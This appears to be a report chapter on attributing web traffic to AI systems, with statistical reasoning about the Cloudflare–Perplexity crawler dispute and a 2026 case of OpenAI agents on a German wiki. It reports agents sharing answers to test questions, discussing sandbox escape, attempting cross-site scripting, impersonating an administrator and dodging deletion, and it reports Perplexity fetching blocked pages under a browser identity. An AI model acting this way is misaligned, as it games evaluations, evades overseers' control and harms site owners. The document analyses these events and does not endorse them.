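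Xu and Li ran a similar test on known clients. Their program generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words from random facts, along with a question about it. In one example, the report spreads laboratory measurements over several paragraphs, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher value. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly. Two scripts that looked for matching words and simple patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models typically took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds, and the scripts took about 0.003 seconds or less.

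A language model was about 4.6 times as likely as the better script to answer a question correctly (0.965 ÷ 0.21), which is the likelihood ratio for one correct answer. Correct answers to several questions would be stronger evidence, although a script that is good at one kind of question may answer all similar ones correctly. The ratio applies only to these two scripts. Xu and Li note that someone who learned the templates could write a better script, and that a client could use a model to pass the test and a simple script afterwards.

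The experiment didn't test the questions on people, who could presumably answer most of them after a few minutes' reading. A visitor who answered correctly within three seconds would probably not be a person, but the answer wouldn't show which model produced it or who ran the model. A site owner can't apply the test to an old log, because the visitor has to be present to answer.

### Perfect scores and rare visitors

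A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a classifier mislabels a share *e* of human visits, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent visits is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a conventional upper limit for the error rate:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*

The limits for human visits in the three studies are:

| Study | Human visits in the test | Errors | Error rate could still be as high as |
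|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, all features | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, all features | About 109 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Xu and Li, random forest | 24 | 0 | 11.7% |

The limits are calculated as if each visit were independent, which overstates the evidence when one person makes several visits. The 24 visits in the last row came from four people. If a classifier tends to get all of one person's visits right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to four, and the limit rises to 53%. The limits also apply only to people like the volunteers, using similar machines for similar tasks.

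When a client is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose an agent makes one in every 1,000 visits to a site, and a classifier detects 99% of the agent's visits but raises a false alarm on 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 visits, 100 come from the agent, and the classifier detects 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 999 of the other 99,900, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

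The mix of visitors in the experiments hides this problem. Wang and colleagues recorded 7,546 visits, and agents made about 7,000 of them, or 93%. If agents were that common on a real site, and the classifier still detected 99% of visits by agents as a group and wrongly flagged 1% of other visits, more than 99.9% of its alarms would be correct.

If the agent makes one visit in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for even half the alarms to be correct. To show that a classifier had a rate that low, by the formula above, researchers would need to test it on around 3,000 human visits, preferably by 3,000 different people, and get no false alarms. The largest human sample in the three studies was 546 visits by 56 students.

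## The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity over undeclared crawling

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of identifying itself as a browser to fetch pages from websites that had blocked its crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare did not know for certain who was behind most of the traffic it described, unlike researchers who send known clients to a test site.

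Cloudflare accused Perplexity of causing requests to a few websites that Cloudflare had set up as a test, and of causing 3 to 6 million similar requests a day to other people's sites. Cloudflare has much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### An earlier complaint

Robb Knight, a web developer, made a similar complaint in June 2024. He had set up his server to refuse AI crawlers by name, then asked Perplexity what one of his posts was about. Gruber (2024) quotes Knight's account, in which Perplexity returned a perfect summary with details it "couldn't have just guessed". The user-agent string for such fetches named Chrome on Windows 10. Pixel Envy's *Perplexity A.I. Is Lying About Its User Agent* notes that the string did not include PerplexityBot, the name of Perplexity's crawler. The requests also appeared to come from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges.

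MacStories' *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites to Block Its Web* describes a cleaner test that two Wired reporters then ran. They created a new website, asked Perplexity's chatbot to summarise it, and watched the server's log. A visit immediately appeared from an Amazon IP address that Knight had also seen. The same address had made at least 822 requests in three months to sites owned by Condé Nast, Wired's publisher. A Condé Nast engineer called that figure a massive undercount because the company kept only a fraction of its logs.

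Wired concluded that Perplexity "almost certainly" operated the machine. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told a reporter that the machine belonged to an outside provider of crawling services (*Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*, Fast Company Middle East). He would not name the provider, citing a confidentiality agreement.

The timing is good evidence that the reporters' question caused the visit, but a supplier's machine could have made it just as quickly as one of Perplexity's own. If the supplier had other customers, some of the 822 requests may have been for them. Cloudflare's larger investigation a year later left the same uncertainty.

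### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared clients, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, with firewall rules. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, report that Cloudflare first confirmed that the blocks were working, then ran its own test:

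1. Cloudflare bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them, and Cloudflare had not made them public in any way that a visitor could discover.
2. It disallowed all automated access in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared clients at the firewall.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains.
4. Perplexity answered with detailed information about the pages, and Cloudflare observed requests from a client that did not give Perplexity's name.

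The undeclared client sent requests from addresses outside Perplexity's published list, switching among addresses and separately run networks. Its user-agent string identified it as Chrome 124 on a Mac. That version came out in April 2024 and was more than a year old by then. Chrome normally updates itself, so the old version number suggests a program more than a person, but it does not indicate whose program it was.

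In one of two further checks, Cloudflare succeeded in blocking the undeclared client as well. Perplexity still tried to answer from other sources, but its answers lost the details of the original pages. This is useful evidence that the client had been supplying the text, because blocking it was the one thing Cloudflare changed.

As the other check, Cloudflare repeated the test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped crawling. When Cloudflare removed the disallow rule and returned a block page instead, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no requests from other clients followed. If unrelated scanners had produced the browser-like requests in the Perplexity test, Cloudflare could have expected similar requests in the ChatGPT test.

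### How much a fresh page can prove

In 2020, Li and colleagues put honeysites on unused domain names, and each site received an average of more than 1,000 requests per day. A tester who asks a chatbot about a new site and then finds a request in the log therefore has to consider whether the request would have arrived anyway.

Suppose a question leads to a request within ten seconds 90% of the time. If the site also gets 1,000 unrelated requests a day, spread evenly, at least one will arrive in a given ten-second window about 11% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a request in that window is 0.90 ÷ 0.11, or about 8. If the question concerns a page with a long random address that gets only one unrelated request a day, the chance of that request arriving in the window by coincidence is 10 in 86,400, and the ratio rises to about 7,800.

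Perplexity's answer is separate evidence, because a scanner that happened to visit at the right moment would not put the page's text into it. If the text existed only on the test server, somebody must have requested it from there, and it must then have reached Perplexity.

A tester can find out which request supplied the text by having the server put a different random code into the page for each request and record it beside the log line. If a code appears in the answer, the tester can look up the request that received it. Li and colleagues used a similar method when they put each visitor's address into the links on a page. Cloudflare does not report using such codes. It also does not give the number of domains and questions or the times of individual requests.

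Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, disputed Cloudflare's basic result, saying that its screenshots "show that no content was accessed", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. Corral and colleagues say the answers included the exact content of the pages. Outsiders could judge the dispute better if they had the full pages, the full answers and the log.

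Perplexity very probably caused the fetches from the test sites, whether or not it ran the client that made them. Cloudflare's account of the test is detailed and fits what Knight and Wired had found a year earlier, although Cloudflare sells the blocking tools that its post recommends and Dwyer called the post a "sales pitch".

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity argued that Cloudflare had misunderstood how an AI assistant works. A traditional crawler visits millions of pages to build a database before anyone asks for them. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Perplexity said its assistant fetches a page when a user's question requires it. Goodwin writes in *AI search fight* that the company compared these fetches to those of a browser or an email client.

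Fetching a page at a user's request differs from crawling a site. Someone who opens a page in Chrome does not consult robots.txt, and it isn't obvious that a program opening the same page for the same person should have to. On this view, the user directs the visit, and "Perplexity crawled the site" is a misleading description of it. In Cloudflare's test, the users were Cloudflare's own staff.

But the argument is about which rules should apply to a fetch. It gives no reason to doubt that Perplexity caused the fetches in the test, and it doesn't explain why they used a browser's name. Perplexity already had a declared client, Perplexity-User, and could have used that name whenever it fetched a page for a user. When Knight complained, Werdmuller (2024) had suggested in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent* that Perplexity probably avoided the declared name for on-demand fetches so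 that sites would not block them.

Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare had mistaken requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for its customers' programs, for Perplexity's own. It said that it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for "highly specialized tasks" that came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and that the 3 to 6 million requests Cloudflare had counted were unrelated traffic.

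Daring Fireball (2025) quotes the part of Perplexity's reply that offered only two explanations, that Cloudflare wanted publicity or that it had mistakenly attributed BrowserBase's traffic to Perplexity. But Cloudflare could have wanted publicity and still been right, or the traffic could have come partly from Perplexity and partly from other BrowserBase customers. Perplexity also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method and declined to answer questions. Perplexity was therefore also inferring when it identified BrowserBase as the source, without knowing in detail how Cloudflare had grouped the requests.

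Dwyer had also said that the bot in Cloudflare's post "isn't even ours". That could be true even if Perplexity caused every fetch in the test. If Perplexity told BrowserBase to open the pages, BrowserBase operated the client and Perplexity was its customer.

### From a few test sites to millions of requests

The client that identified itself as Perplexity-User sent 20 to 25 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare attributed another 3 to 6 million a day, on tens of thousands of domains, to the undeclared client. If both figures are right, Perplexity hid its name in between 11% and 23% of the combined requests.

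Cloudflare says it recognised the undeclared client through "a combination of machine learning and network signals", but it has not listed the signals or given an error rate. It also says that its systems scored all the undeclared activity as automated, and that the client could not pass its challenges for telling people from bots. Any automated browser would produce those results, whichever customer was using it.

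Requests from different customers of a shared browser service can come from the same pool of addresses, through the same version of Chrome, with the same connection settings. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell a person from an agent by TLS fingerprint when both used the same browser on the same computers, and two customers of one service may be just as hard to tell apart.

The test showed that requests caused by Perplexity fit the pattern. To attribute the millions of matching requests to Perplexity, Cloudflare also needed to know what share of them Perplexity caused. If Perplexity's figure of 45,000 is right and all the matching requests came through BrowserBase, Perplexity caused at most 1.5% of them. The test fetches would fit the pattern whether Perplexity's share was 1% or 100%, so they provide almost no evidence for one share over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

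The test is indirect evidence about the total, because it suggests that Perplexity used the undeclared client when a site blocked the declared one. If that was its regular practice, the number of undeclared requests should depend on how often sites blocked Perplexity-User. A total of 45,000 would be about one undeclared request for every 500 declared ones, while Cloudflare's figures imply between one for every eight and one for every three. Cloudflare knows how often its customers blocked Perplexity-User, and publishing that number would help show which total is more plausible. It would not settle the question, because one block might lead to several further attempts and Perplexity might use other services besides BrowserBase.

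Some other observations would separate the explanations much better than the test did:

| Observation | If Perplexity caused nearly all the grouped traffic | If Perplexity caused about 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's test fetches fit the pattern | Expected | Expected |
| An undeclared request follows a blocked Perplexity-User request for the same page within seconds | Common | Rare |
| Requests from another BrowserBase customer fit the pattern | Rare | Common |
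| Perplexity's service goes down for an hour | The grouped traffic falls sharply | The grouped traffic barely changes |

Cloudflare could check the second and fourth rows with its own logs. It could check the third by opening a BrowserBase account, visiting one of its own test sites and seeing whether its system attributed the visit to Perplexity. An independent researcher could make the same visit but would need Cloudflare to disclose how its system classified the visit.

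### Records that could settle the number

Records from BrowserBase and Perplexity could provide more direct evidence. BrowserBase should know which customer's account started each browser session, and when. Perplexity should have records of its users' questions and the pages it fetched to answer them. Someone with access to both could take a random sample of requests from Cloudflare's group and look each one up by time, source address and page.

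A small sample would be enough. Out of 100 requests, nearly all would match Perplexity's activity if Cloudflare was right, but only one or two would if Perplexity's figures were right. If most of the requests did not appear in BrowserBase's records, Perplexity's explanation would fail, although this alone would not show that Perplexity had sent them.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared client for its customers. Cloudflare predicted that the behaviour would change as soon as it published its post, so a later test that found no undeclared crawling would be weak evidence about the traffic in August 2025. The post still had no correction notice in August 2026.

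### A fresh page behind Google

Publishers have since sued Perplexity. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Complaint* (2025), filed in September with the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, accuses Perplexity of copying their websites with PerplexityBot. That crawler identifies itself by name, so a court could decide whether the copying was lawful without deciding who operated the undeclared client.

Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies in October 2025, and its case includes another test with a newly created page. According to The Decoder, Reddit created a post that it says only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's results included the content. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compares the method to tracing stolen money with marked bills, and alleges that Perplexity obtained the text from scraped copies of Google's search results.

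If Reddit's description is accurate, its own log could not have shown Perplexity's involvement, because the log would contain a genuine visit from Googlebot and any later copying would have taken place on other companies' servers. The test could still show that the text reached Perplexity, but it could show that the text came through Google only if Reddit had blocked every other route.

Perplexity responded that it "does not train AI models on content", according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*. That response does not explain how the post got into its answers.

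Reddit's larger figure has the same weakness as Cloudflare's. Reddit alleges that the three scraping companies collected almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. One of them, SerpApi, lists Perplexity as a customer, but Reddit also names KPMG, Morgan Stanley, Shopify and the United Nations as SerpApi customers. A single marked post in Perplexity's answers cannot show how many of those pages the scrapers collected for Perplexity.

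## The wiki edits traced to OpenAI agents in 2026

Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's attribution, and outsiders still cannot tell how much of the traffic it caused. In a later case, four researchers published evidence on 4 September 2026 that AI agents from OpenAI had made thousands of edits to a little-used German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

The researchers reached their conclusion without that confirmation. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the link to OpenAI as one of their educated guesses. They relied mostly on the kinds of evidence covered so far, such as client-chosen names, source addresses and the timing of requests, so the case shows how much an analyst can infer by combining such records.

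### What the researchers found

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their report as a website, collusion.wiki. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. She and Byrd told Reuters that they found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour.

The edits were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents began posting there on 24 May 2026 and made about 17,000 edits, some 13,000 of them in the week from 16 June. People had edited the site only 20 times in the past decade, so there were almost no other edits to separate from the agents', unlike on a busy wiki.

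The wiki also publishes records that most site owners keep private. It saves nearly all edits and publicly logs its visitors' IP addresses, so outsiders could study who read the pages and who wrote them.

According to the posts, the agents were answering timed questions about public statistics, usually five in a row. One agent had almost 16 minutes for its first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, then 65 seconds for a follow-up. Many agents received the same questions, and they used the wiki to share answers.

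The researchers relied on six main pieces of evidence to link the agents to OpenAI:

- **Names.** The agents gave themselves more than 3,700 names, including OpenAIResearcher, OAIResearchMar26 and OpenAIJul3Watcher. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.
- **Azure addresses.** Of the roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure. OpenAI trains and runs its models on Azure and on other companies' machines.
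- **Fetch-tool requests.** In June, the researchers counted 380,901 requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT-User, its page-fetching tool.
- **Reads after writes.** When an edit arrived from Azure, a request for the same page usually followed from a ChatGPT-User address within several minutes.
- **Office visits.** From 21 June, visitors came from 13 addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and browsed as people do. The researchers attributed another 42 addresses with similar behaviour to OpenAI employees.
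- **The stop.** The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. On 22 June, a day after the office visits began, they stopped, and the only later edits were on 1 and 2 July.

### Three explanations

At least three explanations could account for these records:

- **Internal agents.** OpenAI's own staff ran the agents, for example to train or test a model.
- **An Azure customer.** Another company rented machines from Azure and ran agents on OpenAI's models.
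- **An impostor.** Someone used other software and gave the agents names that pointed to OpenAI.

If an Azure customer was responsible, the agents would be "OpenAI's agents" only in the sense that OpenAI had built the model. The customer would have run them, and probably given them their instructions too. Evidence that an OpenAI model took part is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI ran the agents.

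### Names that anyone can choose

A username is as easy to invent as a user-agent string. An impostor who wanted to blame OpenAI would be more likely than anyone else to use names like OpenAIResearcher, so the names alone raise the probability that an impostor made the edits.

Other details make an impostor less likely. About half the accounts did not mention OpenAI, and an impostor would have had little reason to leave the name out so often. The dates in the account names also fit the task, since each agent had apparently been told that it was running on a different, randomly chosen date. And someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would probably not have spent weeks posting on a wiki that almost nobody read.

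### What 98.5% measures

The Azure figure is the share of the agents' edits that came from Azure addresses, not the probability that an editor at an Azure address is an OpenAI agent. An analyst would have to know how many other Azure customers were editing wikis to work out that probability.

Suppose 2,000 programs edit wikis from Azure in a given month and OpenAI runs 20 of them. Even if all 20 use Azure for every edit, a program chosen at random from the 2,000 has only a 1% chance of being OpenAI's.

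The figure is more useful as evidence that the edits had a common source. Thousands of unrelated users would probably have rented machines from several cloud companies, while one operator could easily rent nearly all its machines from a single company. The percentage doesn't explain why about 255 edits came from elsewhere.

The Azure addresses are weak evidence of whether the agents were internal to OpenAI or belonged to a customer that ran them on Azure. Such a customer's agents would always appear at Azure addresses, whereas OpenAI might have used Azure or another provider. If there was an 80% chance that OpenAI's internal agents would use Azure, the likelihood ratio of internal agents to a customer's is 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8, which slightly favours the customer.

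collusion.wiki notes that OpenAI relies on Azure more than any other leading AI company does. This makes OpenAI more probable than, say, Google or Anthropic, but OpenAI's customers can rent from Azure too.

### The fetch tool and the timing of its requests

The ChatGPT-User requests are much better evidence that OpenAI's systems took part, because they came from addresses on its published list.

An impostor could still have caused such requests by asking ChatGPT to open the wiki's pages. The impostor would have needed to automate ChatGPT on a large scale to produce June's 380,901 requests, about 12,700 a day, in support of a deception when nobody was watching.

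The timing connects the edits from Azure to the reads from ChatGPT-User. Without it, they could have been the work of unrelated parties that happened to use the same wiki. If the wiki had 5,000 pages and the fetch tool's requests were spread evenly over them and through the day, each page would get about 2.5 requests a day, and the chance of one arriving in any given five minutes would be about 0.9%. The requests usually followed an edit within minutes, which is far too often for coincidence under those assumptions.

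This is strong evidence that the edits did not come from an impostor. It is much weaker evidence against an OpenAI customer, because a customer's agents run on OpenAI's models and might also have used OpenAI's fetch tool.

### The visits from OpenAI and the end of the edits

Public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, and 13 of the visiting addresses were in OpenAI's blocks. This is good evidence that people on OpenAI's office network opened the wiki, but it does not show how many did.

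The other 42 addresses are weaker evidence because the researchers describe them as employee addresses with very similar behaviour, which is less specific than a registration. On one later day, 33 of the addresses they attributed to employees visited the wiki, and that day accounted for 30% of all the page views they attributed to OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI's staff might have looked at the wiki under any of the three explanations. They could have been investigating a customer's misuse of a model, or posts by an impostor using the company's name. In either case, somebody would first have had to find the wiki, and outside researchers found it only two months later. If the agents were internal, staff could have found the wiki's address in the agents' output.

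The activity stopped the next day, which suggests that someone at OpenAI ended it, and the researchers consider this likely. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites the visits just before the stop as part of the evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The stop may have had other causes. The tasks may have ended on schedule, or OpenAI may have suspended a customer's account. The wiki's administrator was also deleting pages, although the deletions had not stopped the agents before. One agent noticed that the administrator was working in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The edits on 1 and 2 July show that the stop was not complete.

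### Working the odds

To combine these records, an analyst must estimate how probable each record would be under each explanation. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The starting shares assume that OpenAI's customers on Azure run more agents than OpenAI's staff do, and that impostors are uncommon.

| | Internal agents | Azure customer | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 30% | 60% | 10% |
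| Many names refer to OpenAI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearly all edits come from Azure | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| ChatGPT-User reads the pages in large numbers, soon after edits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's staff visit and the edits stop a day later | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Final share | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.003% |

Multiplying down each column gives 1.728 for internal agents, 0.108 for an Azure customer and 0.000048 for an impostor. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the final shares.

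The names alone would raise the impostor's share from 10% to 25%. The fetch-tool requests then almost rule out that explanation. The 0.003% figure is not very reliable, because it comes mostly from two small invented probabilities and because the real explanation could be one that the table leaves out.

Comparing internal agents with a customer gives a clearer view of where the conclusion comes from. The prior odds are 1 to 2. The names double them, Azure multiplies them by 0.8, the fetch-tool evidence doubles them again, and the visits and stop multiply them by 10:

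(1 ÷ 2) × 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 10 = 16

The posterior odds are therefore 16 to 1 in favour of internal agents. Without the visits and the stop, they would be 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting shares and on how strongly the visits and the stop favor internal agents. If an Azure customer was ten times as likely as OpenAI's staff to run such agents, the final odds fall from 16 to 1 to 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. With the original shares, the odds fall to 4.8 to 1, or 83%, if the visits and the stop were three times as probable for internal agents as for a customer, instead of ten times.

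### Records that overlap

The table has four rows for six pieces of evidence because some of them are closely related. If the agents used ChatGPT-User to read one another's posts, that would produce both many requests and short delays after edits. An analyst who counted these two separately, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for each, would double the odds from 16 to 32 without learning anything new.

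The visits and the stop also belong together, because the visits may have led to the stop. The last row first estimates the chance of the visits, then the chance of the stop given that the visits had happened:

- **Internal agents:** 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- **Azure customer:** 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- **Impostor:** 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003

OpenAI could shut down its own agents or suspend a customer, but it would have had little control over an impostor's machines. An impostor would have had to stop that day for some other reason.

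Counting each visiting address as separate evidence would cause a much larger error. With these numbers, a visit from OpenAI's office is five times as probable if the agents were internal as it is if they belonged to a customer. Multiplying that ratio once for each of the 13 addresses would give 5¹³, or more than 1.2 billion. But the visitors probably did not all find an obscure wiki independently, since one employee may have sent a link to the others. Counting each of the 17,000 edits, 3,700 names or 380,901 requests separately would cause the same problem, because one decision to start a batch of agents could have produced them all.

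Even the remaining rows may overlap. A customer whose agents ran in OpenAI's own software might be more likely both to use ChatGPT-User and to have agents that call themselves OpenAI researchers. If the fetch-tool evidence had a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.3 for customers whose agents used such names, the odds that the agents were internal would fall from 16 to 9.6.

### Why the researchers doubted that a customer was responsible

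The researchers gave further reasons for favoring the explanation that the agents were internal to OpenAI. OpenAI lets users of Codex, its coding product, run agents on cloud machines, but the researchers say that no program can start those machines automatically. The number of agents on the wiki would have required automation, so the only customer they considered as an alternative was one that had set up its own machines on Azure.

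They also argued that running thousands of agents for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company. This makes it less likely that an ordinary customer ran them, but some companies could afford to, and a company whose business is building agents would have a reason to test them in large numbers.

The questions resembled an artificial training or test exercise, and the researchers could not find them in any public collection. Either OpenAI or a customer could have written them for private use, so their absence from public collections is only weak evidence of which one did.

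Agents tried to attack the wiki with cross-site scripting, which plants code in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers, and to impersonate its administrator. The researchers thought the safeguards on OpenAI's products for outside customers would probably have blocked at least one of these attempts. This is a better argument, but its strength depends on how often the safeguards fail, which outsiders don't know.

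These reasons should raise the odds above 16 to 1, but it is hard to estimate by how much. Scale, cost and the style of the questions are not fully independent evidence, since a large artificial exercise would produce all three.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI did not accept the attribution at first. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company would review the report once it was published. The spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI already knew something about the wiki activity.

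On 5 September, OpenAI posted a statement on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. OpenAI admitted that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". It called this the "wiki incident" and described it as misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. It said the incident was similar to others it had already disclosed.

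OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence about the operator than anything in the wiki's logs. The company has its own records of the agents it runs. The admission also embarrassed it when it was already facing criticism over Hugging Face, so it would have had little reason to accept blame for a customer's agents or an impostor's.

But the statement covered much less than the researchers' report. It did not name DseWiki or any other site, or give the number of edits or when they took place. It also did not confirm that employees had visited the wiki on 21 June or that OpenAI had stopped the agents the next day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately reply when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

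Other sources supplied some of what the statement left out. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so its confirmation did not help establish when OpenAI first knew.

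### Which model, which team and for what purpose

OpenAI's statement did not name the model that the agents used. The usernames do not reliably identify it either, because an agent called OpenAIResearcher could use any of the company's models. The agents may not all have used the same model, since OpenAI might have been comparing several or might have replaced one version with another during the six weeks.

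The statement did not identify a team either. An address registered to OpenAI might have been used by the people who ran the agents or by security staff investigating them. Both groups would have viewed the same pages from the same office.

The researchers also said that they did not know whether the agents were being trained or tested. In training, a developer uses the results to adjust the model so that it does better on later attempts, while in testing the developer only records them. Both can involve thousands of agents answering the same timed questions, and a website can receive the same requests from either.

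News reports were often more definite than the evidence allowed. Nolan wrote that OpenAI was assessing the agents on evaluation tasks, while Ars Technica wrote that the exercise was probably an internal test of hacking ability. The questions covered subjects such as tobacco use in 1990, which would be odd for a hacking test. The agents did discuss hacking, but apparently as a way to do better on these questions.

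The number of agents is uncertain too. The researchers counted more than 3,700 names, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have chosen the same one. They also noted that they could see only what the agents had posted on the wiki, not the chain of thought that OpenAI holds.

### Traces on other websites

Within days, other investigators were reporting similar posts elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. They had looked for three main kinds of match with DseWiki:

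- **Strings.** The same piece of data appeared on another site at around the same time.
- **Usernames.** The same name, or a similar one, appeared on both.
- **Questions.** The posts dealt with the same obscure statistics, such as how common cancer was in Iowa.

A long identical string is the strongest of these, because two unrelated authors are unlikely to produce it independently. A similar username is weaker, and a question about cancer in Iowa could also come from a student or a health official. Some investigators also traced posts to Azure addresses, but this helped only a little, for the same reasons as on DseWiki.

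The investigators' counts differed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 previously unreported sites, Von Arx's group found credible traces on 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked how many sites its agents had used.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes the agents on these sites as "seemingly built by OpenAI". The agents made only about 30 edits from May to July on one of the sites, a teacher's chemistry wiki, so an analyst has much less to compare there than on DseWiki, where they made 17,000.

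Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that most of the finds were small and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI referred to "several internet sites", which means there was more than one but does not confirm any particular find.

### Imitations after the report

A post's value as evidence depends heavily on its date. Before 4 September, few people outside OpenAI could have known what the agents called themselves or which questions they were answering. From that day on, anyone could read thousands of their posts and imitate them.

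Suppose that, before the report, half of the agents' posts and one in 10,000 unrelated posts matched the agents' pattern of name and question. The likelihood ratio for a matching post is 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000. If readers then begin writing imitations, and one unrelated post in 20 matches, the ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10.

A wiki's edit history gives some protection against backdated fakes, because the server supplies the date. Someone who wrote a fake post in September could not make it appear in June's history without access to the server. Text-sharing sites that show no date, or let the author set it, don't offer this protection.

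The search can also produce false finds. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same names and phrases on other sites. This method finds imitations as readily as originals, and it may also find copies, because the researchers had put their own copy of the wiki online. An AI agent that opens hundreds of suspect pages also leaves its own requests in their logs, and a later investigator may mistake these for requests from the agents under investigation.

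### Wikimedia's wording

A month after the report, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own search. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The foundation published a list of the edits, almost all of which were tests on pages that general readers would not see.

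The foundation also reported heavy automated traffic from agents that it attributed to OpenAI in the same way, and said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Both the source of the traffic and its role in the outage are uncertain. If there were an 80% chance that the traffic came from OpenAI's agents and, given that it did, an 80% chance that it helped cause the outage, the whole claim would have a 64% chance of being right.

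The Wikimedia Foundation runs its own servers, so it could examine records that outsiders could not. But it said its investigation had focused on agents operated by OpenAI. Other companies also rent machines and run agents that edit pages, and a search for OpenAI's agents is less likely to reveal that theirs behaved the same way.

### The scans of a UN statistics site

In late September, the researcher Rowan Howard-Jones linked OpenAI's agents to a public data site run by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026) reports that agents accessed the site more than 16,000 times between April and the end of June. They appeared to be looking for public statistics, like the agents on DseWiki.

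Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports that it was "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's, based partly on labels in the requests. The client supplies the text of a label, so a label is easy to forge. It is more convincing if it matches something that nobody outside the operator could have known at the time.

The total of 16,000 requests adds little to the evidence that they came from OpenAI, because many scripts could send roughly 180 requests a day. An analyst would also need a reason to treat all the requests as one group, as with Cloudflare's count of undeclared requests.

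"Highly likely" is a fair way to report such a conclusion if readers do not take it as confirmation. If it means a probability of 90%, one in ten attributions described this way will be wrong. Howard-Jones used data from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce had graded their own evidence of agent activity as higher or moderate confidence in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*.

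The UN attribution named no model or product. "OpenAI's agents" could therefore mean a model in training, a model under test or a commercial product carrying out a customer's request. These possibilities differ in who set the task, and the number of requests does not show which is correct.

OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the attribution when reporters asked. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the findings and had contacted the UN to offer a detailed explanation. OpenAI placed the case within a wider review of how its models had behaved in training and evaluation, so these agents may also have been internal. It said the full review could take months.

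## Signed requests and operator records

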